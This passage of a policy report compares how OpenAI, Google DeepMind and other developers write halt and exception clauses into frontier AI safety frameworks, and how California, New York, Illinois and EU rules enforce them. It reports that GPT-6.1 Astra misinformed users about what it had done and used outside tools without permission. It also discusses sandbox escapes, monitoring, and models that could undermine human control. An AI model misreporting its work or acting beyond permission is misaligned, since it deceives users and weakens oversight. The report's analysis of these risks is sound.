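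OpenAI resumed training three weeks before it published its account of the tests on 23 October, so the public had no chance to question the evidence first. The company now trains its frontier models using a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It hasn't described those safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

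### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The reasons appear in a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, which Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes at length. The model was more deceptive than Astra, sometimes misinforming users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when this might have been unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models affected by the training pause.

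OpenAI's decision to withhold a successor to Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of the company holding back a model because a safeguard was missing. On 1 September, OpenAI had required models with Astra's cyber abilities to meet a very high standard of alignment. The successor, which presumably had abilities at least as great, failed on alignment. The framework has no pass mark, so OpenAI could have released the model anyway and argued that monitoring made up for the weakness.

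It's less clear that the framework was the reason. CEO Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. An assistant that lies about its work is both dangerous and a bad product, so there were commercial as well as safety reasons for the decision. It therefore reveals little about what OpenAI would do with a model that customers wanted but its safety staff didn't. The decision also didn't stop development, because OpenAI hopes to do further RL on the same base model (the model before RL).

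The cancellation also weakens the case for relying on Astra's test results. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, and within a month the next version was worse. One model's good behaviour evidently doesn't carry over to its successor, so each version needs its own evidence.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case before RL training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: training the model to behave, containing it, and monitoring it. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up their training data, penalise models that cheat on tasks, track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set limits beyond which training can't proceed. They should have their best models attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses. They should also keep tamper-proof records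 of what agents did, and a serious alert should page a member of staff and automatically pause the run.

The automatic pause and the testing of sandboxes address what went wrong nine days earlier, and the limits on test recognition address the doubt about Astra's perfect score. But OpenAI presented these as best practices and asked for feedback. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines cover only RL training, not a model's release or its use by employees. Mowshowitz wasn't sure they would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put the company "miles ahead" of where it was.

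OpenAI's report on the September incident shows that it was already using safety cases for training. By late October, it had made intensive red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and testing can proceed. So the practice is firmer for OpenAI's own training than the word "aspirational" suggests, although OpenAI can still change it without amending its framework.

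On 18 November, OpenAI published a broader account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. This fills a gap in version 2 of the framework, where most of the safeguards for High models apply to external deployment. Employees may give a model access to company code, internal messages and the wider internet, and the July incident showed that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it.

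At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. During training, when the company knows less about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Later it relies more on alignment and on controls built into its products. Compensating controls are therefore part of the normal procedure, and a research model can train despite weak evidence of alignment if the sandbox is strong enough.

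The approach is sensible if the layers fail independently. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each miss 5% of escape attempts. If the misses are unrelated, both fail in only 0.25% of attempts (0.05 × 0.05). If the same weakness defeats both, they fail together in as many as 5%. Flaws like the vulnerability that could have hidden agents' actions make joint failure more likely. OpenAI seems to have learned this lesson for its network. After the September incident, it added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the incident.

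The account is weaker on approval. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas such a review is the normal step under version 2. "May" could reflect the larger number of decisions, since a small group of senior staff can't examine every research job. OpenAI could make clear when review is required by listing the decisions that always go to the group, starting with any further training of a Critical model.

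### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the work had already begun. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by the start of December. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described OpenAI's testing under the existing framework.

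Version 2, with its marginal-risk clause, therefore still determines when OpenAI may proceed without its usual safeguards. OpenAI has been selling a Critical model for three months under a framework it had expected to update first. Its newer practices are stricter in several ways, but they are scattered across blog posts, none of which establishes which rule applies if a practice conflicts with the framework.

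Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common rules for the industry. Each time a model was about to exceed an agreed capability limit, its developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. To pass the first limit, the developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites its own pause as a costly choice made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

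Under this proposal, a developer would need its safeguards before crossing the limit. That would have helped with Astra, whose Critical abilities OpenAI discovered when the model was already well into development. But the proposal depends on predicting when a model is about to cross the limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some kinds of improvement. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

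## Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would not let its models' capabilities outpace their safeguards. Its current framework doesn't mention a halt. An internal body must still accept the remaining risk before Google can release a dangerous model to outsiders, but the company has so much discretion over what is acceptable that it hardly needs an exception clause.

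### From alert to approval

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* on 17 April 2026. It was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each is the smallest set of abilities that could let a model without safeguards cause severe harm. Three concern misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern AI research. A model crosses the lower one if Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially, and the higher one if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

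Google sets an alert threshold a little below each critical capability level (CCL). Suppose the CCL for cyberattacks corresponds to solving 80 of 100 test problems, and the alert threshold is 70. A model that solves 72 triggers the alert, because a later version might reach 80 before Google runs the full tests again. Staff then assess how close the model is to the CCL and write a response plan, which usually means adding protections. If they decide that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the test was badly designed, but it also lets Google raise the threshold to 75 without outside approval.

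If a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) for misuse, engineers build safeguards, test how easily attackers can defeat them, and assess the remaining risk. They must support this assessment with a safety case. A body that Google calls "the appropriate governance function" then reviews the safety case, and Google releases the model externally only after that body finds the risk acceptable.

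Google also recommends a level of security against theft for each CCL, using RAND's five-level scale. For the three misuse CCLs, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures such as background checks and simulated attacks to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends level 3 for the lower research CCL and level 4 for the higher one.

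Version 3.1 added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their circumstances, that Google can't rule out that they would undermine human control. Reaching either level also requires a risk assessment, but not a safety case.

### How the hold disappeared

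| Version | If protections aren't ready | What needs approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google "would" hold deployment or development, or take other steps to the same end | No approval step described | Not named |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The response plan "may involve" a hold | Response plans and general release | Bodies "such as" three named councils |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a hold | All external release, and large-scale internal use of models at a research CCL | "The appropriate governance function" |
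| 3.1, April 2026 | No mention of a hold | External release, and high-risk internal use of models at a research or stealth threshold | "The appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind's firmest promise is its original one, in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). If a model triggered the early warning tests before its protections were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. Either option had to ensure that the model would not reach a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate security, or be deployed at a CCL without appropriate safeguards. A more precise test could show that the model was further from a CCL than Google had thought, but it couldn't replace the protections once the model got there.

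The word "appropriate" weakens version 1.0, because Google had drawn up several levels of security and deployment safeguards but hadn't yet decided which level each CCL required. One unusually concrete deployment level called for safeguards that would keep the number of incidents below a figure fixed in advance, and allowed release only after testers had shown that the safeguards met this target. Such a target would have made it possible to test whether a substitute was equivalent, by checking whether it met the target too. Google dropped these deployment levels in the next version and replaced them with a safety case for each model.

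Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) also made pausing optional. If the available protections might not be enough, Google's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" while it prepares better ones. Google could therefore conclude that its protections were inadequate and continue training without violating this provision. The company did name the bodies likely to approve a response plan, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

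Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the hold sentence and no longer described what happens to development when protections are late. It also removed the names of the councils and the requirement that someone approve the response plan. But it made the check on release stricter. Version 2.0 had required an approved safety case only before general availability, while version 3.0 required one before any external deployment of a model at a misuse or research CCL.

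Version 3.0 also listed its conditions for accepting risk after the words "if, for example", which would have let Google accept a model for reasons that weren't on the list. Version 3.1 deletes "for example", a small improvement that the change log doesn't mention.

### Doing without an exception clause

The current rule on external release is a conditional halt, because Google can't release a model if the governance function doesn't accept the risk. The rule on further development is much looser. Google "deems" the risk acceptable if certain conditions hold, but it doesn't restrict development to those cases or give a default action for a model that fails the conditions. Those conditions include security but not safeguards against misuse. To meet the security condition, Google can either reach the recommended level or "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate".

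The second way has much the same effect as an exception clause. Suppose a Google model reaches the cyber CCL, but the insider protections in Security Level 2+ will not be ready for another three months. Google already has ordinary level 2 security, as does a rival with an equally capable model. Google can judge its security adequate because it matches the rival's, and continue training that day. It can also release the model as soon as the governance function accepts the risk of misuse. Under version 1.0, Google would have had to keep the model from reaching the CCL until the security Google considered appropriate was in place. Under version 2.0, a hold would have been one option in the response plan.

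Google's phrase combines two kinds of clause used by other developers, a substitute and a rival-based adjustment, and is easier to satisfy than either. Anthropic's 2025 clause required a substitute to give the same level of assurance as the original, but Google requires only adequate security. OpenAI must confirm a rival's carelessness, announce any reduction and stay more protective than the rival, whereas Google may simply match "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". Google doesn't specify which models, so if three rivals have level 1, level 2 and level 3 security, the wording lets it compare itself with the one at level 1. Matching a rival is only one of Google's examples of adequate security, so the company could give some other reason for considering its security adequate. There is no time limit, and Google doesn't have to tell anyone that it has relied on the phrase.

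Google's third example is that the benefits of openly releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks. Protecting weights from theft is pointless if anyone can download them, but this example means that deciding to release the weights also removes the requirement to protect them. Google doesn't explain who weighs the benefits or what evidence they need.

Google may also consider rivals' models when it assesses the risk of misuse for its deployment safeguards. If an equally capable public model has weaker protections, Google's own release is "less likely to materially increase risk". This is one of several factors, and the governance function must still accept the total risk. Google sensibly omits this factor from the corresponding list for the two research CCLs, where much of the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause has no such limit.

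Google measures how much a model helps attackers by comparing what they could do with it to what they could do without any generative AI. A rival's release therefore can't bring a Google model back below a misuse critical capability level (CCL). The same was true of Anthropic's models under its 2025 policy.

The defence of this flexibility is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it aims for protections in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". It also says it can't always predict which protections a future model will need, so it may choose them when the model reaches the threshold. That is a good reason not to fix every safeguard in advance, but it does little to justify not saying what happens while the chosen safeguard is still being built.

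### Security that depends on everyone else

Google recommends security levels for the whole field of frontier AI. The company believes they will be effective only if every developer applies them, and will otherwise be "of limited social utility". For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends level 4 but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. Google doesn't promise to adopt level 4 alone, though it doesn't quite refuse to.

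The argument is partly right. If five developers had equally dangerous models, each with a 10% chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance that at least one model would be stolen in a year would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If only Google cut its own chance to 1%, the total would fall to 35%. If all five did, it would fall to 5%. Thieves need only one of the models, so most of the benefit depends on the other developers reducing their risk too.

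Still, cutting the chance of a catastrophic theft by six percentage points is valuable. The argument also assumes that the five models are equal. If only Google has the dangerous model, the risk depends entirely on Google's own security, and Google could cut it from 10% to 1% without anyone's help. Google therefore has less reason to wait the more advanced its model is. The framework seems to allow for this, since it compares Google's security with that of *similar* models, and a clear leader would have no similar models to compare with. But Google could then rely on the general wording and still judge its security adequate.

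If every developer may match its peers, all of them can stay at level 3 without breaking their own frameworks, even while each believes that level 4 is necessary. Google could avoid this by promising to adopt level 4 by a certain date if some number of named competitors promise the same.

### Use inside the company

For the misuse CCLs, Google requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model to outsiders. Employees may use a model without these safeguards even after it has crossed the cyber threshold. Google says its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal with the risk of employee misuse.

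The rules are stricter when the danger may come from the model itself. Before a "high-risk internal deployment" of a model at a research CCL, the governance function must accept the risk. Google's examples of high-risk use are building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. Version 3.0 applied this rule to large-scale internal use instead. The new wording seems better, because a few employees who let a model rewrite the company's access controls could do more damage than thousands who use it to draft emails. But someone at Google has to decide which uses are high-risk, which is harder than measuring the scale of use.

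The stealth threshold introduces this kind of control earlier. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess whether the model might act against the company's intentions, including in internal use. If the risk is unacceptable without further safeguards, Google writes that these "will be applied". This is one of the firmest sentences in the framework, but it doesn't require employees to stop using the model while engineers add the safeguards.

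### Nobody named

Version 3.1 has a new governance section of only three sentences, which says that Google has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has escalation procedures. A GovAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version a meaningful improvement overall, particularly for its earlier thresholds and stronger security. However, the researcher criticises the governance section for omitting who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher also notes that Google may involve outside experts "as needed" but does not commit to when.

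The missing names matter more since a reorganisation last summer. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), citing Quartz, reports that Google moved 90 specialists from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Their team assesses whether Google's models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Several members worried that the move would limit their independence and access to the people who build the models. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, replied that its work wouldn't change and it would keep its access, computing resources and staff numbers. Google said that bringing its safety teams together would give them more influence.

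Either side could be right, because moving the assessors out of the laboratory frees them from managers who want to ship a model but places them among people whose job is to protect the company's position with governments. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the team can stop a release or only advises someone who can, so they can't judge how much the move matters.

Under its disclosure rules, Google *aims* to share relevant information with governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety" and sharing would help safety. This is the closest the framework comes to describing a dangerous model without adequate protection, but it includes no instruction to withdraw the model or stop training it.

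### Gemini 4 Argon

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public for the time being. Only a group of trusted cyber defenders got access at first. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* quotes Google as saying that it would "iterate on guardrails" and then make Argon widely available "as soon as possible". According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, Google wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the sandboxes in which the model runs.

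This closely resembles the hold on deployment described in version 2.0, although Google had removed that sentence a year earlier. It shows that Google will delay a commercially important release even when no written rule requires it. The hold didn't apply to the trusted defenders or Google's internal teams, who received a version without cyber guardrails so that they could use its full abilities to find and repair software flaws.

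Google needed no exception for its employees, because the misuse safeguards don't apply to them, or for the defenders. A footnote in version 3.1 of its framework lets Google skip the full capability assessment before a "low-risk" external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. The footnote allows this even when the model has reached a CCL, as long as there is a safety case. Whether Google relied on the footnote isn't public. Giving defenders a head start is probably good policy, and vetting them is a real safeguard. But when a model can find unknown flaws in hospital software, safety depends on the quality of the vetting, and Google's framework sets no standard for it.

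The safety report followed in October. Its main finding, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google "cannot rule out" that Argon, without protections, is "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the stealth threshold. Google responded with new safeguards and a system for monitoring the model when it acts as an agent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also reports that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end, so the lower research CCL presumably doesn't apply yet.

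Google's framework requires a response plan for a model that is "approaching" a CCL and a safety case for one that has reached it, but the line between the two can be unclear. In such cases, Anthropic's 2025 policy treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Google has no equivalent rule, so a model can stay in the "approaching" category while the company decides how much protection is enough. There is no sign that Google used this ambiguity to do less for Argon.

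It is harder to tell whether what Google did was sufficient. In the model card, a shorter summary, Google states that the results of simulated attacks "satisfied required launch thresholds", which Mowshowitz didn't find reassuring. He complains that the 217-page report often gives scores without enough information to interpret them and that Google keeps its safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. He thinks that the three leading laboratories have made reasonable practical decisions so far, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

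### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that differ mainly in how firmly each company promises to stop. METR's yes-or-no count of halting conditions can't show these differences. The frameworks may have changed since then.

Microsoft's framework of February 2025 has the clearest halt commitment of the four. If Microsoft identifies a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause both development and deployment until its protections are sufficient. The framework has no special rule for substitutes and doesn't need one, since Microsoft may choose any sufficient protection. A rival's careless release could still reduce the risk that Microsoft has to mitigate, because Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models.

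Amazon promised that month not to deploy a model above one of its critical thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The promise concerns deployment, so a late safeguard needn't interrupt training. Amazon also defines its weapons threshold by how much a model helps beyond what existing tools offer. If those tools include rival models, a rival's release could put Amazon's model back below the threshold, where the promise no longer applies. This can't happen under Google's framework because its baseline is fixed.

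Meta's framework, also from February 2025, provides for stopping development if a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" can have the same effect as a marginal-risk clause. Once a rival's model enables the same attack, Meta's no longer does so uniquely, and the duty to stop arguably lapses. OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards for such a reason, while Meta would only have to conclude that its model was in a lower category.

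xAI's framework of August 2025 treats a halt mainly as an emergency response. If xAI learns of an imminent threat, the steps it may take include temporarily shutting down a system whose continued operation would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. That could help with a model already causing trouble, but it doesn't tell xAI's engineers to wait when a safeguard is six weeks late. For release, xAI set a more concrete condition, that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty of the forbidden requests in its tests. A substitute filter could be checked against that number, which is more than Google's "adequate" allows.

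## Laws that hold developers to their published frameworks

California requires the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. New York will require this from January 2027 and Illinois from 2028. None of the three states prescribes particular safeguards, so a developer that proceeds under a broad exception clause is usually obeying the law. The European Union's code of practice is stricter, because companies that sign it may proceed only if they have determined that the remaining risk is acceptable, whatever exceptions their frameworks contain.

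Larkfield, the fictional developer, is now six weeks late with its required biology filter. Suppose its framework contains the invented clause from the start of this report, which allows release with "alternative measures that offer comparable protection" for a renewable 90 days if the Chief Safety Officer approves. The officer approves a weak substitute in which software flags suspicious conversations and staff read them the next morning, when the user already has the answer. Larkfield then puts the model on sale. It earns more than $500 million a year and trained the model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it meets the size thresholds in all three state laws.

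### California

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including setting capability thresholds, applying protections, and reviewing whether those protections are adequate before releasing a model. The statute doesn't define "adequate" or specify what a developer must do if its protections fall short. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency" and accepted that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

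Larkfield must comply with its framework, which includes the exception, so releasing the model without the filter is not in itself a violation. Compliance depends on whether reading conversations the next morning offers "comparable protection". The state's Attorney General could argue that it doesn't, because staff can't take back an answer the model has already given. Larkfield could argue for the looser reading, that it need only match other companies, and a judge would have to decide between the two.

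Small changes in the wording would change what the Attorney General has to prove:

| Larkfield may release the model with | The Attorney General must show that |
|---|---|
| measures that offer comparable protection | the measures protect the public less well |
| measures that the Chief Safety Officer judges to be comparable | the officer made no such judgement, or didn't make it honestly |
| measures that the company considers appropriate | the company never considered the matter |

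Anthropic's 2025 clause, with its "same level of assurance", was like the first row. Google DeepMind's current wording, which lets the company "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, is closer to the third. A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording like the third row's.

Procedural conditions are much easier to enforce. If the officer never approved the substitute, or the 90 days ran out without renewal, Larkfield has broken its framework, and the Attorney General could prove it with a few emails. A named approver and a fixed deadline are therefore more useful in a legally enforced framework than in a voluntary one.

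The statute prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks. Its good-faith defence protects statements that were honest and reasonable, but it doesn't extend to the duty to comply. If Larkfield reasonably believed that its substitute was comparable and announced that it had followed its framework, the defence would cover the announcement. But if a court then found that the substitute wasn't comparable, Larkfield would still have failed to comply.

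California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the duty covers, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. The section doesn't specify whether six weeks of sales without the filter would be one violation or many, which could matter more than the maximum.

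SB 53 does more for disclosure. By the day of release, Larkfield must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of its framework. An honest summary would probably mention the substitute, so customers would learn of it on the first day, whereas Larkfield's own clause would let it wait until the next risk report to tell them. But this duty applies only to new or substantially modified models, so Larkfield would not have to publish a new summary if the filter broke a year after release and it used the exception then. Larkfield may also redact details to protect trade secrets or security if it describes the kind of information it removed and explains why.

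A developer can also avoid a requirement by amending its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose Larkfield makes the filter optional on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. By then the model has been on sale for four weeks under a rule that nobody outside the company has seen. The Attorney General could argue that Larkfield still had to follow the published framework on 2 March, since the statute requires a company to publish the framework it complies with. That seems the better reading, but the 30-day allowance gives Larkfield a counterargument. The statute also sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors don't use filters" might be enough.

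### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly on providers of the most advanced models, whatever their frameworks contain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: testing models, assessing and mitigating "systemic" risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models), reporting serious incidents, and protecting models against theft and attack. A company can sign the Code of Practice to show how it meets these duties. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way.

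Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or signatories can foresee that they soon won't be, they must fix the problem before proceeding. They must withhold the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market as necessary, then add protections and repeat the whole assessment. The commitment covers training as well as release, unlike Amazon's promise and much of Google's framework.

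A signatory must define acceptable risk in advance. For the main risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describes the protections each tier requires. It must explain why applying these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may understate what a model can do and users may find ways around its safeguards.

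The officer's approval would therefore not be enough for Larkfield. If an attacker can get weapons advice overnight and be gone by morning, the company would struggle to call the risk acceptable, even without a safety margin. It could restrict the model to vetted laboratories for six weeks, since the Code lists limited access among its examples of protections. Larkfield's exception clause could still determine who inside the company chooses the substitute safeguard, but the company couldn't use the clause to justify a safeguard that leaves the risk too high.

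Because Larkfield writes its own criteria, it could define acceptable risk generously, or count a rival's unfiltered model as a reason why its own adds little risk. Measure 4.2 has no exception for careless rivals, but it doesn't expressly bar a company from using such reasoning in its criteria. As a check, Larkfield must defend the criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of the company confirming it.

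The Code is more flexible about security. A signatory may replace most of the listed security measures with alternatives that "achieve the respective mitigation objectives", if it explains to the AI Office how they do so. These alternatives are compensating controls with no time limit, and they count as equivalent if they serve the same purpose. A company may also skip the Code's security commitment if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption works like a marginal-risk clause, but it is fairly safe because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one, and outsiders can test the free model. The exemption doesn't cover safeguards against misuse, so Larkfield would still need its filter.

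Larkfield must also give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and how the company decided to proceed. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, Larkfield may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must submit an interim version with these reasons without delay. The extension gives Larkfield no extra time to build the filter. The company does not need the AI Office's permission to release the model, whereas a nuclear plant that wants relief from a safety requirement may have to ask its regulator.

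At least once a year, signatories must review how well they have followed their frameworks and record any departures, with reasons. Larkfield could leave the late filter out of this review, because using an exception the framework permits isn't a departure from it. Leaving the filter out of the Model Report would be harder, because that report has to justify the actual level of risk.

The Commission couldn't enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Officials with access to the model could test Larkfield's substitute themselves, and a recall would probably cost the company far more than California's fine.

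### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies California's central duty, so Larkfield would be in almost the same position there. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation of its own framework or of another main duty under the act, and up to $3 million for each later one.

California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two requirements as identical. But a prosecutor could argue that a single line permitting "appropriate alternatives" isn't detailed enough for New York's law, which would give the state some control over the vaguest exceptions.

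The original RAISE Act bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. No exception clause could have permitted the release after that determination. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text omits the ban and cuts the maximum fines by 90%.

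The act prohibits a large developer from operating in New York without a current disclosure statement, but the statement only has to list names, addresses, owners and contacts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and may write rules, including extra reporting requirements. The office could probably require developers to report each use of an exception. A rule setting minimum safeguards would be harder to defend, because the office's rules must implement the act, which doesn't require any particular safeguard.

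Illinois adds a check on whether companies do what their frameworks require. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Before the signing, the law firm Akerman argued that neither California nor New York yet had a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks.

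An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the developer. The auditor reports any material deviation from the act's requirements and the reason for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

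An auditor at Larkfield could check that the officer approved the substitute, that the board was told, and that someone had evidence the substitute was comparable. If all three were true, the auditor would have no deviation to report, however weak the clause. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority, and might notice that the officer has never refused a request. But the audit is annual, so the six weeks would probably be long over, and in that version the auditor has no power to stop a release.

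So neither New York nor Illinois sets a minimum level of protection that an exception can't lower. At most, each sets a minimum for what the framework must contain. A framework must describe how the company applies protections, and a clause allowing Larkfield to ignore all of them would arguably leave nothing to describe, but that argument would apply only to the most blatant exceptions.

### OpenAI's two documents

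All these duties depend on which document counts as the company's framework. OpenAI (2026) already had a Preparedness Framework when it published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It designates the new document as its framework under California law and as the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI designed the new document to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond them.

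The new document has three capability tiers. In cybersecurity and biology, the upper two closely match the High and Critical thresholds. The document omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt work on Critical models and has no marginal-risk clause. Instead, it has one general rule, that OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". It sets no numerical limit on that risk and applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released.

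If OpenAI had trained Astra in breach of its halt promise, California's Attorney General would therefore have had difficulty treating this as a violation of the company's legal framework. A prosecutor might argue that an appendix of the Preparedness Framework is binding because the new document refers readers to it for "additional detail" on who approves releases. That argument is weak, because a reference to further reading isn't a promise, though New York's demand for detail should make it more plausible. The rule on misleading statements seems more promising. If OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, even if the policy isn't binding.

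A reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that if every ambition in a safety policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would remove the ambitions, and the public would learn less about what the company hopes to do. The drawback is that a state may not be able to enforce the promises people quote. Three months before the new document appeared, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework. Anyone bringing a similar complaint to California now would first have to show that the broken promise is also in the legal document.

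OpenAI could weaken its protections without breaking its Preparedness Framework if it met all four conditions of the framework's marginal-risk clause. But the document that California enforces is separate and doesn't include that clause, so OpenAI would still have to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable. Under the EU Code, it would also have to explain why to the AI Office.

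## Nuclear plants with safety equipment out of service

An American nuclear plant may lawfully keep running for days with a required piece of safety equipment broken. The plant's licence sets a time limit in advance and requires the operators to shut down the reactor if the equipment still doesn't work when the time runs out. Changing the licence requires approval from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the NRC can approve a change quickly. In the winter of 2016 it extended the limit twice in two weeks for an Arizona reactor with a wrecked generator, and NRC staff disagreed about whether it should have.

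### Shut down or follow the licence

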